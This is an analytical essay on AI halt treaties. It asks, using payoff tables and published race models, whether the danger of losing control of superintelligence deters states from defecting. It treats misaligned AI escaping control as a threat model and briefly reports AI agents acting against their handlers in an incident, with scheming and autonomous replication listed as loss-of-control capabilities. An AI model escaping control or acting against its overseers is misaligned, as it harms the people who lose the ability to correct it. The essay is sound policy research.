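# Does the risk of losing control of an AI system deter states from breaking an AI halt?

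## The argument that a dangerous AI system also endangers its owner

An AI halt is an agreement between states to stop training or developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated point. That point can be an amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, whatever the resulting system could do. (Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) The point can also be a dangerous ability, called the trigger capability. Development then continues until tests show that some system has this ability, at which point the halt takes effect.

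An early version of the idea concerned companies. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described a scheme in which a developer that finds dangerous capabilities in its model pauses the related work, other developers are told and pause too, and work resumes only after safety precautions are in place. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published an account of "tripwire capabilities", abilities dangerous enough to call for strong and possibly costly safeguards. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the idea to states, including at least the United States and China, which would act once AI comes "too close to loss of control". In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a way to implement this. Large training runs would be audited, and an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test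 advanced systems, would have authority to pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

Automated AI research is a good example of a trigger. In 2024 a group of international scientists, including Turing Award recipients, proposed as a red line that no AI system should be able to improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and help. A halt based on that line would begin when tests showed a system designing and training a better successor on its own. But the line is blurry because, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out, nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval.

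No such halt exists. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither step includes enforcement or verification, and neither would restrain development. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed mandatory safety thresholds in November 2026. But he still considers a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026), partly because authoritarian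 states might then build advanced AI first.

That worry is about defection, in which a party to the halt continues development, openly or in secret. The temptation to defect may be strongest just when the halt is triggered. If the trigger is automated AI research, a state that has a system capable of it also has the best available help for building the next one. The essay *AI breakout time* (2026) illustrates this with rough percentages. Because each model speeds up work on its successor, getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. So the higher the negotiators set the trigger, the less time a defecting state would need to reach that capability.

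*Why I think pause is impossible* adds an argument from the theory of repeated games. Rivals who expect to deal with each other indefinitely can sustain cooperation, because each can punish the other later for cheating. But if AI gives its owner an advantage that compounds, the others eventually capitulate and can no longer punish the owner. One successful defection would then bring far more than continued cooperation. Both essays are based on how AI research might go rather than on measurements of it, and the size of the gain is open to dispute. But a government only has to believe the gain is large to be tempted.

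The reply to these arguments is that a dangerous AI system also endangers its owner. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who works on treaty drafts, contrasted superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A bomb gives its owner an advantage over opponents, but Scher argued that a superintelligence is "self-destructive" because a misaligned one, which pursues something other than what its developers intended, kills its owner along with everyone else. If he is right, a system dangerous enough to trigger the halt is also bad to own, and a state gains less from breaking the halt than it seems to. The offset is the amount by which the owner's own expected loss reduces the benefit of breaking the halt. Its size depends on how likely the system is to be misaligned and how bad the loss would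 be.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its owner's intentions in ways the owner cannot stop or reverse. Less severe incidents do real damage but stay contained. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* cites the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case where AI agents acted in ways their human handlers had not intended. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers the most severe outcomes, which range from a permanent loss of human autonomy to extinction.

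How much the danger to the owner offsets the temptation to break a halt depends heavily on which part of this range a government has in mind. A state that expects at worst an embarrassing break-in and an expensive clean-up has little reason to give up a decisive advantage. The owner's loss matches or exceeds the value of that advantage only near the top of the range.

The danger also has to threaten the system's owner, and not every trigger for a halt measures that. Scher and colleagues distinguish the harms of AI as an increasingly capable tool (cyberattacks, new biological weapons, mass surveillance), which they think humanity can probably survive, from AI that permanently disempowers people. A state might reasonably halt over the first group. But if a system's only dangerous capability is helping its user design a pathogen, the owner can keep it away from everyone else and feel fairly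 safe, so the danger does little to offset the temptation to defect. Automated AI research supports the argument better. It is the capability that makes defection so tempting, and Scholefield and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government published in January 2025, lists AI development among the capabilities associated with loss of control, along with scheming, autonomous replication and offensive cyber skills.

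Even then, a test that fires the trigger measures what a system can do, not how likely loss of control is. Scholefield and colleagues describe such testing as an immature science and cite the British AI Security Institute's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. Two governments could therefore agree that the trigger has fired and still disagree about the risk of continuing.

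### Two games

Game theorists use small payoff tables to describe the choice between keeping and breaking a halt. In this example, two states, A and B, each get 0 under the halt. Winning the race is worth 10, and losing it to the rival is worth −20. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so each can expect the average of 10 and −20, which is −5. The example leaves out the risk of losing control for now. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

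| | B keeps the halt | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the halt | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |
| A builds | 10, −20 | −5, −5 |

A does better by building whether B keeps the halt (10 against 0) or builds (−5 against −20). B reasons the same way, so both build and end up at −5, although both would get 0 if they kept the halt. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual building is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone.

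The model can also include a one-in-five chance that the first system built, by either side, escapes control and each side loses 90. A state that builds alone then gets 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 90 with probability 0.2, for an expected payoff of 8 − 18 = −10. Recalculating every cell this way gives a different game.

| | B keeps the halt | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the halt | 0, 0 | −34, −10 |
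| A builds | −10, −34 | −22, −22 |

If B keeps the halt, A now prefers to keep it too (0 against −10). If B builds, A still prefers to build (−22 against −34). This game is called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, one where both states keep the halt and one where both race, and both states prefer the first. A state that trusts its rival has no reason to break the halt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would break the halt even if it trusted its rival completely. A state that doubts its rival may have to consider how likely the rival is to build anyway.

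### When breaking the halt pays

The step from the first table to the second comes down to a single comparison. Write V for the value of winning safely, D for the loss to each side if control is lost, and q for the probability of loss of control that the decision-maker assigns to building the system. Measure V and D against life under the halt, and suppose the rival is certain to keep it. Then defection pays when

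(1 − q)V > qD

The left side of the comparison is the prize, discounted by the chance of never collecting it, and the right side is the offset. In the second table, the payoff of building alone fell from 10 to −10. The offset accounts for 18 of that drop, and winning less often accounts for the other 2. The harm from losing to a rival, denoted K, does not appear in the comparison because a rival that keeps the halt cannot win.

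Rearranging gives a threshold of q = V/(V + D). A state does better by keeping the halt if it puts the probability of losing control above this threshold, which is 50% if D equals V, 10% if D is nine times V, and 1% if D is ninety-nine times V.

So a modest risk is enough to deter a state that thinks the harm from losing control would be many times as large as the benefit of winning. But by the same formula, a state that thinks the harm would be only a quarter as large as the benefit would go ahead at any risk below 80%. A state that puts the risk at 2% would hold back only if it thought the harm would be more than 49 times as large as the benefit.

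The relevant q is the decision-maker's own estimate of the risk, so a reckless government with a low estimate will defect however high the true risk is. D covers only what the state stands to lose, and harm to other countries counts only as far as the government cares about it. The comparison also leaves out the chance that the project fails outright and any penalty for getting caught, both of which would make defection less attractive.

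### Where the formal argument began

Roussel and colleagues trace the formal study of such races to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

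Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but it also takes on extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.) With two fully hostile teams (e = 1) and μ = 1, safety is one half, and so is the probability of disaster. With five such teams, that probability is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the probability of disaster in the model rises from one half to two thirds.

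The offset already operates here. Two hostile teams stop at s = 1/2 instead of abandoning every precaution, because the winner is exposed to the danger from its own AI. But the payoffs keep the offset small. Armstrong and colleagues set a successful project at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, with e no greater than 1. They mention teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to the other's success, but set that case aside. The scale also leaves out a disaster worse than total defeat by an enemy, since both are worth 0 at full enmity (e = 1).

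A team that is sure to lose if it plays safe may therefore accept a very high risk of disaster. At e = 1, a gamble with a 99% chance of disaster is worth 0.01 to it, while letting the rival win is worth 0. At e = 0.5, it would accept any risk of disaster up to 50%. No estimate of how terrible extinction would be can change these numbers, because the scale has no value lower than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements might move teams away from the equilibrium, but the model has no outcome in which nobody builds, so teams cannot choose a halt.

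Later models drop this assumption and allow a disaster to be worse than defeat. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, for example, the harm from a disaster can exceed the entire benefit of a safe win. The risk of disaster can then outweigh the benefit of winning.

Writers take three positions on whether the danger to an AI system's owner deters states from breaking a halt. Some argue that this danger can make breaking a halt against a state's own interest. Others answer that a catastrophe shared by all deters nobody, since a state that holds back may still suffer one caused by its rival. A third group accepts the risk and considers losing to a rival the greater danger. They disagree about whether the rival will stop, whether owners believe they can control what they build, how governments weigh the risk, and how far governments' estimates differ from the laboratories'.

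## The case that breaking a halt is against a state's own interest

People who want their country to race for superintelligence tend to assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to know this. On this view, a government that cares about its survival cannot let a rival get there first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make a race self-defeating. A technology that could overwhelm any rival's military could provoke a war before anyone finished building it. If the state that built it lost control, it could overwhelm that state too. Even under perfect control, it would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

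They argue against the proposal for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But their argument applies just as well to a state considering breaking a halt it has joined, since that state would seek the same advantage and face the same dangers.

### The price of a decisive advantage

Superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a nuclear-armed rival to treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories before the system was ready, hoping to keep the war limited.

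They see only three ways for the builder to avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The builder might keep the project secret, which is hard to do with huge data centres, their power supply and a large research staff. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. Espionage doesn't help the builder either, because a rival wipes out the builder's lead if it can steal the system and has more reason to attack if it can't. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) draws a parallel with the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, and the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than at any other time in its history.

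The danger of war gives a state another reason not to defect, but it isn't part of the offset, because it would exist even if the builder could control the system perfectly. The danger also depends on a rival noticing the project. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that distributed training or much more efficient algorithms could make a superintelligence project harder to tell apart from civilian AI work. A state that expects to go undetected has little reason to fear a pre-emptive attack, but it is no less likely to lose control of its system.

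Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in the decisive advantage should also believe in a higher risk from losing control. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. If a system could defeat the militaries of great powers, losing control of it would threaten the existence of the state that built it, which is about as severe as a loss can be. Loss of control would also be more likely. A lead is decisive only if the leader's AI pulls far ahead of every other AI system before rivals can catch up or intervene. That probably takes a very fast jump in capability, for instance because AI systems have automated AI research. Control methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and a fast jump leaves little time to find replacements.

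This is the best part of the argument because it ties the risk to the value of winning. A government can't consistently assume an enormous V (the value of winning safely) and leave q (the probability of loss of control) where it would be for a modest improvement in AI. But a higher q doesn't guarantee that the state holds back. If D, the loss from losing control, is nine times V, and V then doubles while D stays fixed, the risk needed to deter defection rises from 10% to 18%. So q would have to nearly double to deter as strongly as before. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to expect q to rise with V, but they don't estimate how fast.

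Even a system that obeys its owner could destroy the political order at home. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because it requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight. Katzke and Futerman aim this argument at Americans who want to race in order to protect liberal democracy. It probably carries less weight with China's leaders, and it might not deter an American president who expected to control the system.

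### How sure a state has to be of its rival

Katzke and Futerman's argument that these dangers make a halt stable relies on defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states act mainly to prevent threats to their survival. On this view, a state wants superintelligence only to keep a rival from having it first. If the rival keeps the halt, building superintelligence adds danger without adding security. The situation is then a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to keep the halt as long as it expects its rival to do the same. This argument works well against people who say they would race purely in self-defence. But a government that wants dominance for its own sake still has something to gain from building superintelligence, and would weigh that gain against the risk.

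Katzke and Futerman also give an example without that trust. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers any Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about survival would build the system, since a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance.

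By the same arithmetic, this government would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10%, which is a demanding standard for inspectors to meet. Yet Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work, because states can tolerate more doubt when mutual restraint is much better than a race. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that builds alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table describes a trust dilemma only if the second number in each cell is the row player's payoff.) Compared with building, holding back gains a state 8 if its rival complies and loses it 1 if the rival builds. So a state does better on average by holding back as long as the chance of its rival building is below 8/9, or 89%.

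The two limits, 10% and 89%, are far apart mainly because the examples make different assumptions about how bad it is to lose the race. The first assumes that a rival's superintelligence is as bad as extinction, so a state that holds back alone may lose everything, while the second assumes that holding back alone is only slightly worse than racing. The first example also leaves out war and domestic upheaval. If those raised the total risk of building to 40%, the United States would hold back at any chance of a Chinese breakout below 40%. All these numbers are invented and can't show how good verification has to be, but the first example seems closer to how advocates of racing see the stakes.

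One such advocate, Hunter Ash, argues that nuclear deterrence is the wrong model for AI. A state can build nuclear weapons and leave them unused, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, and a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that an agreement could work only if the probability of doom were well above 50%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, replies that, if so, building AI is more like launching nuclear weapons than building them. When both sides can retaliate, each prefers not to launch if the other doesn't, but would rather strike first than be struck. Ash's 50% threshold also holds only if D equals V.

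Ash does have a point about defeat. The harm of defeat is irrelevant while the rival keeps the halt, but it affects how much doubt about the rival's compliance a state can tolerate.

### When a shared cost changes the game

A model from RAND, an American research organisation, gives an exact condition for when danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B.

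If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c when AGI arrives. This harm includes misuse and conflict between great powers as well as loss of control, and it is the same whether one or both accelerate.

If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

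(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt (RAND calls it a coordination game) when c is the larger. For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2 before the cost. The table shows one country's expected payoff with a cost below 2 and a cost above it.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
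| Stays at baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

If a country is certain its rival will stay at the baseline, it does better by accelerating when c = 1 (a payoff of 7 against 6) but by staying at the baseline too when c = 3 (6 against 5). If the rival accelerates, the country does better in this model by accelerating too, however high c is, because it bears that cost either way.

In this version, countries choose only once. Abraham and colleagues also study versions with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and AI products bring in ordinary returns until it does. Those returns can undo the effect of the shared cost, c. In the example with c = 3, if each country picks a pace and sticks to it, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will break the agreement for an extra return of about 0.11 per round. If the chance is 50%, the extra return has to be 1. So when the shared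 cost is high, it deters better as AGI gets closer, which helps a halt that begins only at a trigger capability. When the shared cost is low and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to break the agreement grows as AGI gets closer.

Countries could also threaten to respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently. In the model, that threat can sustain restraint if AGI is probably many rounds away and mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime than a race. The threat is a weaker deterrent near the end, when few rounds are left to punish a country that accelerates.

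Repetition has a worse effect in another RAND model, from Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The model starts with a game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side ends up sabotaging the other. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Adding a build-up of existential and systemic risks, including misalignment, to the model could create conditions for cooperation. In both RAND models, then, shared danger makes cooperation possible but not certain.

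### How costly loss of control has to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad loss of control has to be before a state prefers to pause, and some of their results are stronger than RAND's. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Whichever state wins, its own safety level determines the risk for both. The model has five quantities:

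- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, measured against a safe win.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small lead nearly decides the race, and when it is high, the result is closer to a coin toss.
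- s is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The racing state therefore has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay that presents the paper's argument to general readers, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, as Scher does. It adds that the builders of the atomic bomb could test it and measure its yield, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

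Write π for the chance that state i wins against state j. The expected payoff of state i is

π[sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + (1 − π)[sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The first bracket is what the state can expect if it wins, and the second is what it can expect if its rival wins. The chance of winning is

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−(lead + sⱼ − sᵢ)/σ))

where the lead is Δ for the state in front and −Δ for the one behind. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost equal to an extra lead of 0.15.

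All the figures below come from these formulas, with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. If two equally capable states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time, for a payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two payoffs are equal at C = 1.59, so a state keeps a mutual pause if it thinks loss of control is at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good.

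A state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning, and it suffers the catastrophe if the rival wins and loses control. Its payoff is 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C if it races too. Pausing alone is better only if C is at least 8.86.

The general formulas, with r for the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, are

keep a mutual pause if C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × r − 1

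pause alone if C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × r − 1

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to distinguish four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a race are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Two equally capable states are in Preemption when C is below 1.59, in Trust when it is between 1.59 and 8.86, and in Safe Harmony when it is above 8.86.

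At C = 2, for instance, they are in Trust. Each cell lists the row state's payoff first.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| State races | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

By pausing, a state gains only 0.05 if its rival also pauses and loses 0.19 if the rival races. It will therefore pause only if it thinks the chance of the rival racing is below about 21%. At C = 5, it will pause even if it puts that chance as high as 80%. So verification can be imperfect, but how imperfect depends on C. When C is just above 1.59, a state must be nearly certain that its rival will pause.

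Both thresholds fall if there is less to win (to 0.81 and 5.91 with W = 0.7) or if racing does less to decide the winner (to 0.76 and 2.16 with W = 1 and σ doubled to 0.2). RAND's model has no equivalent of the second threshold, because no cost in it is high enough to make a country hold back alone. In this model, a state that pauses can still win, and would do so safely, so its restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe even when its rival races. In RAND's model, one accelerating country imposes the full cost on both.

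### The state that is behind

The results change when one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause or both race, and the laggard has 12%. The leader will keep a mutual pause however low the cost C is, even zero, because it expects to win either way and would rather win safely. It will pause alone if C is at least 1.35. The laggard will keep a mutual pause only if C is at least 3.56, and will pause alone only if C is at least 16.38.

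At C = 2, this is the world of Subversion. The leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race, because pausing is worth 0.51 to it and racing only 0.45. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38% and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The chance of catastrophe is then 38% of 15%, or just under 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

So in this model the state that is behind is the most likely to break a pause. When one state leads by 0.2, the laggard breaks a mutual pause at costs between 1.59 and 3.56, where equally capable states could sustain one. Above 3.56, both states pause and neither has to trust the other, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did. Equally capable states still need trust until the cost reaches 8.86.

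*Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on an online forum, gives the laggard the opposite advice, which is to stop openly. A laggard that cannot win the race "might as well lose with a lower chance of takeover risk". Stopping openly takes pressure off the leader, which can then slow down and make its system safer. If there is even a small chance that the leader does so, the laggard gains some safety and gives up nothing.

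The post lists four conditions for this advice. The laggard must be unable to catch up at current speeds, and the leader must not slow down enough out of caution for the laggard to overtake it. The laggard must also prefer surviving under the leader's dominance to an AI takeover. Finally, coming second must bring no benefit, because the first to reach a critical level of capability controls the world. The leader should pause only if it can see whether the laggard resumes and can still win if both resume.

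The post reaches the opposite result from Roussel and colleagues' model because it assumes that the laggard cannot win. In the model, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38% when the cautious leader pauses. The post's first two conditions rule this out. A chance of winning gives the laggard a reason to take the risk of racing. Without one, it has nothing to gain from racing and can think only about its safety.

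The laggard's incentive to pause also depends on whether the leader can respond. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states choose at the same time, so the laggard can't influence the leader by pausing. Suppose instead that the leader can watch the laggard and respond, with C at 1 and the same lead of 0.2. The leader then pauses if the laggard pauses and races if it races. The laggard gets 0.12 from pausing and −0.05 from racing, so it should pause even though it has a 12% chance of winning a race. At C = 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard gains nothing by pausing first. A leader that is more afraid of its own system can therefore give its rival less reason to pause.

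The post's author has since abandoned most of the argument because they think AI progress may not be smooth enough for it to hold and a short pause probably wouldn't solve alignment. The argument is also of limited use for a halt. A state that is sure it cannot win may cooperate readily, but few governments with a serious AI programme are likely to believe they cannot win.

### A pause is not a halt

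The biggest problem with applying these models to a halt is that someone always builds the system. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI arrives even if both countries stay at the baseline. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so a mutual pause ends with one of them winning safely. Their pause amounts to slower and perfectly safe development. (This also means that σ doesn't really capture the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence, although the paper describes it that way.)

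This may make keeping the agreement look more attractive than it is. Two equally capable states that pause together each keep an even chance of the full prize, but nobody gets the prize under a halt. Let u be the value of life under a halt, where 1 is a safe win and 0 is a safe but total defeat. A state that breaks the halt while its rival keeps it now wins for certain if its project works, so its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15C. It keeps the halt if C is at least (0.85 − u)/0.15. This threshold is 2.33 for a state that thinks life under the halt is as good as an even chance of winning (u = 0.5), and 5.67 for one that values the halt no more than defeat (u = 0).

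Both figures are well above 1.59. But the comparison can also favor the halt. A government happy with its present position might put u at 0.7, and then C only has to be 1. A powerful state that expects to stay powerful has more to lose by building than one that feels it is in decline.

The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which median forecasts of human extinction are around 5% and between 38% and 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of a very bad outcome. They chose 15% as a reasonable reading of these results, which they admit are uncertain. But the surveys covered the risk from advanced AI in general, whereas the model uses the extra risk from racing compared with pausing. The two are equal only if a pause removes all danger, as the model assumes. If a pause left a 5% risk, racing would add only 10 percentage points.

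Changing the 15% also has an odd effect, because the model uses one number for both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. The thresholds for equally capable states are as follows.

| Risk from racing | Keeps a mutual pause from | Pauses alone from |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C = 2.93 | C = 5.16 |
| 15% | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| 30% | C = 0.58 | C = 21.27 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to keep. But it makes a state far less willing to pause alone, because a rival that takes more risk also moves faster. Risk and speed may rise together when states go faster by skipping safety work, but there is no reason for them to do so if the danger comes from the technology itself. With a risk of 5% and the same speed advantage as in the 15% case, the threshold for keeping a mutual pause rises from 2.93 to 6.77. The exact figures therefore mean little on their own, and a government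 would need separate estimates of how dangerous racing is and how much it speeds up the project.

No one knows what value governments assign to C, either. Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people worry about loss of control, but not that any government considers it 1.59 times as bad as winning is good. A government can found a safety institute and keep racing. *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

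Finally, both models give the two states the same estimate of the cost. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work, but a disagreement could lead both states to race. Suppose one of two equally capable states puts C at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The second state would break a mutual pause, since its estimate is below 1.59. The first would much prefer to keep the pause, but if it knows what its rival believes, it expects the rival to race. It then races too, because its estimate of 5 is too low for it to pause alone.

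## The case that a shared catastrophe deters nobody

In RAND's model, a shared harm can't restrain a country whose rival is already accelerating. David Tan, a finance researcher at universities in Kuwait and Australia, builds a theory of the whole AI race on this situation in a May 2026 draft, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He argues that the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect a state's decision to build if the catastrophe would hit its rival just as hard, which would make the offset zero.

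### How the catastrophe cancels

Two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays an investment cost, I. If the leader keeps control of the system, the two states divide its value, V, with a share S going to the follower. Tan expects S to be close to zero, because the leader would dominate the follower militarily and economically. If the leader loses control, with probability q, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

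leader: (1 − q)(1 − S)V − qD − I

follower: (1 − q)SV − qD

Both contain −qD, the expected loss from the catastrophe. A state that compares leading with following subtracts the second payoff from the first, and this term disappears:

(1 − q)(1 − 2S)V − I

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The state does better by leading whenever the result is above zero, whatever the value of D. The probability q still matters, but only because a system that escapes control brings its owner no prize.

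Suppose winning is worth 10, each state loses 90 in a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is one in five, the investment costs 1 and the follower gets nothing. The leader can expect 8 − 18 − 1 = −11, and the follower −18. If each state loses 900 instead, the leader can expect −173 and the follower −180. Leading is better by 7 in both cases. The state knows how dangerous the system is and expects to lose by building it, but it expects to lose even more if its rival builds it. With these figures, it would choose to lead at any risk below 90%.

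In Tan's model, the follower gets a payoff of 0 if the leader defeats it safely, the same as if nobody built anything. That seems too high, since Tan describes the follower's defeat as a loss of sovereignty. If the payoff were −20 instead, the advantage of leading would grow from 7 to 23.

### The suicide region

Tan also works out when building would be worthwhile for its own sake. The leader's expected payoff is above zero only if V is greater than

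(I + qD) / ((1 − q)(1 − S))

which Tan calls the survival threshold. It is 23.75 in the example with D at 90. But a state prefers leading to following as soon as V exceeds 1.25. If V lies between these two figures, each state wants to go first with a system that it expects to do it more harm than good. Tan's name for this range is the "suicide region".

The region widens as D grows. At D = 900 the survival threshold rises to 226.25, while the lower limit stays at 1.25. It would be easy to misread this as showing that greater danger makes states more reckless. A state that could win a prize of 10 builds whether D is 9, 90 or 900. At D = 9 that is a good bet, because the survival threshold is only 3.5, and at D = 90 it is a terrible one, but the state's behaviour is the same. (Tan's algebra has two slips here. The paper gives the width of the region with the wrong sign, and its condition for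 the region to exist doesn't follow from the thresholds. If the follower gets nothing, the region exists whenever q and D are above zero.)

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to Washington and Beijing. In an ordinary market, nobody builds a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but according to the article, states would if the prize were supremacy and the alternative were certain defeat. The article also claims that both governments already understand that the technology is unsafe. Tan's model can't confirm this, because it only shows what a government would do if it accepted that the risk was real and was sure that its rival would build.

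### The contrast with nuclear retaliation

The idea that a big enough disaster restrains everyone comes largely from nuclear deterrence, and Tan argues that it doesn't carry over. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back survives, so waiting is worth about 0. A first strike brings V if it destroys the enemy's arsenal. If it fails, with probability q, retaliation costs the attacker D. Striking therefore pays only if V is greater than

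(I + qD) / (1 − q)

This threshold rises with D. With the same figures as before, it is 23.75, so a state would not strike for a prize of 10. As the enemy's arsenal becomes more secure and the chance of a successful first strike approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit.

Like Hunter Ash, Tan attributes the difference to retaliation, which the loser of an AI race could not carry out. The Lowy article concludes that mutually assured destruction is no longer a deterrent but "merely a baseline condition".

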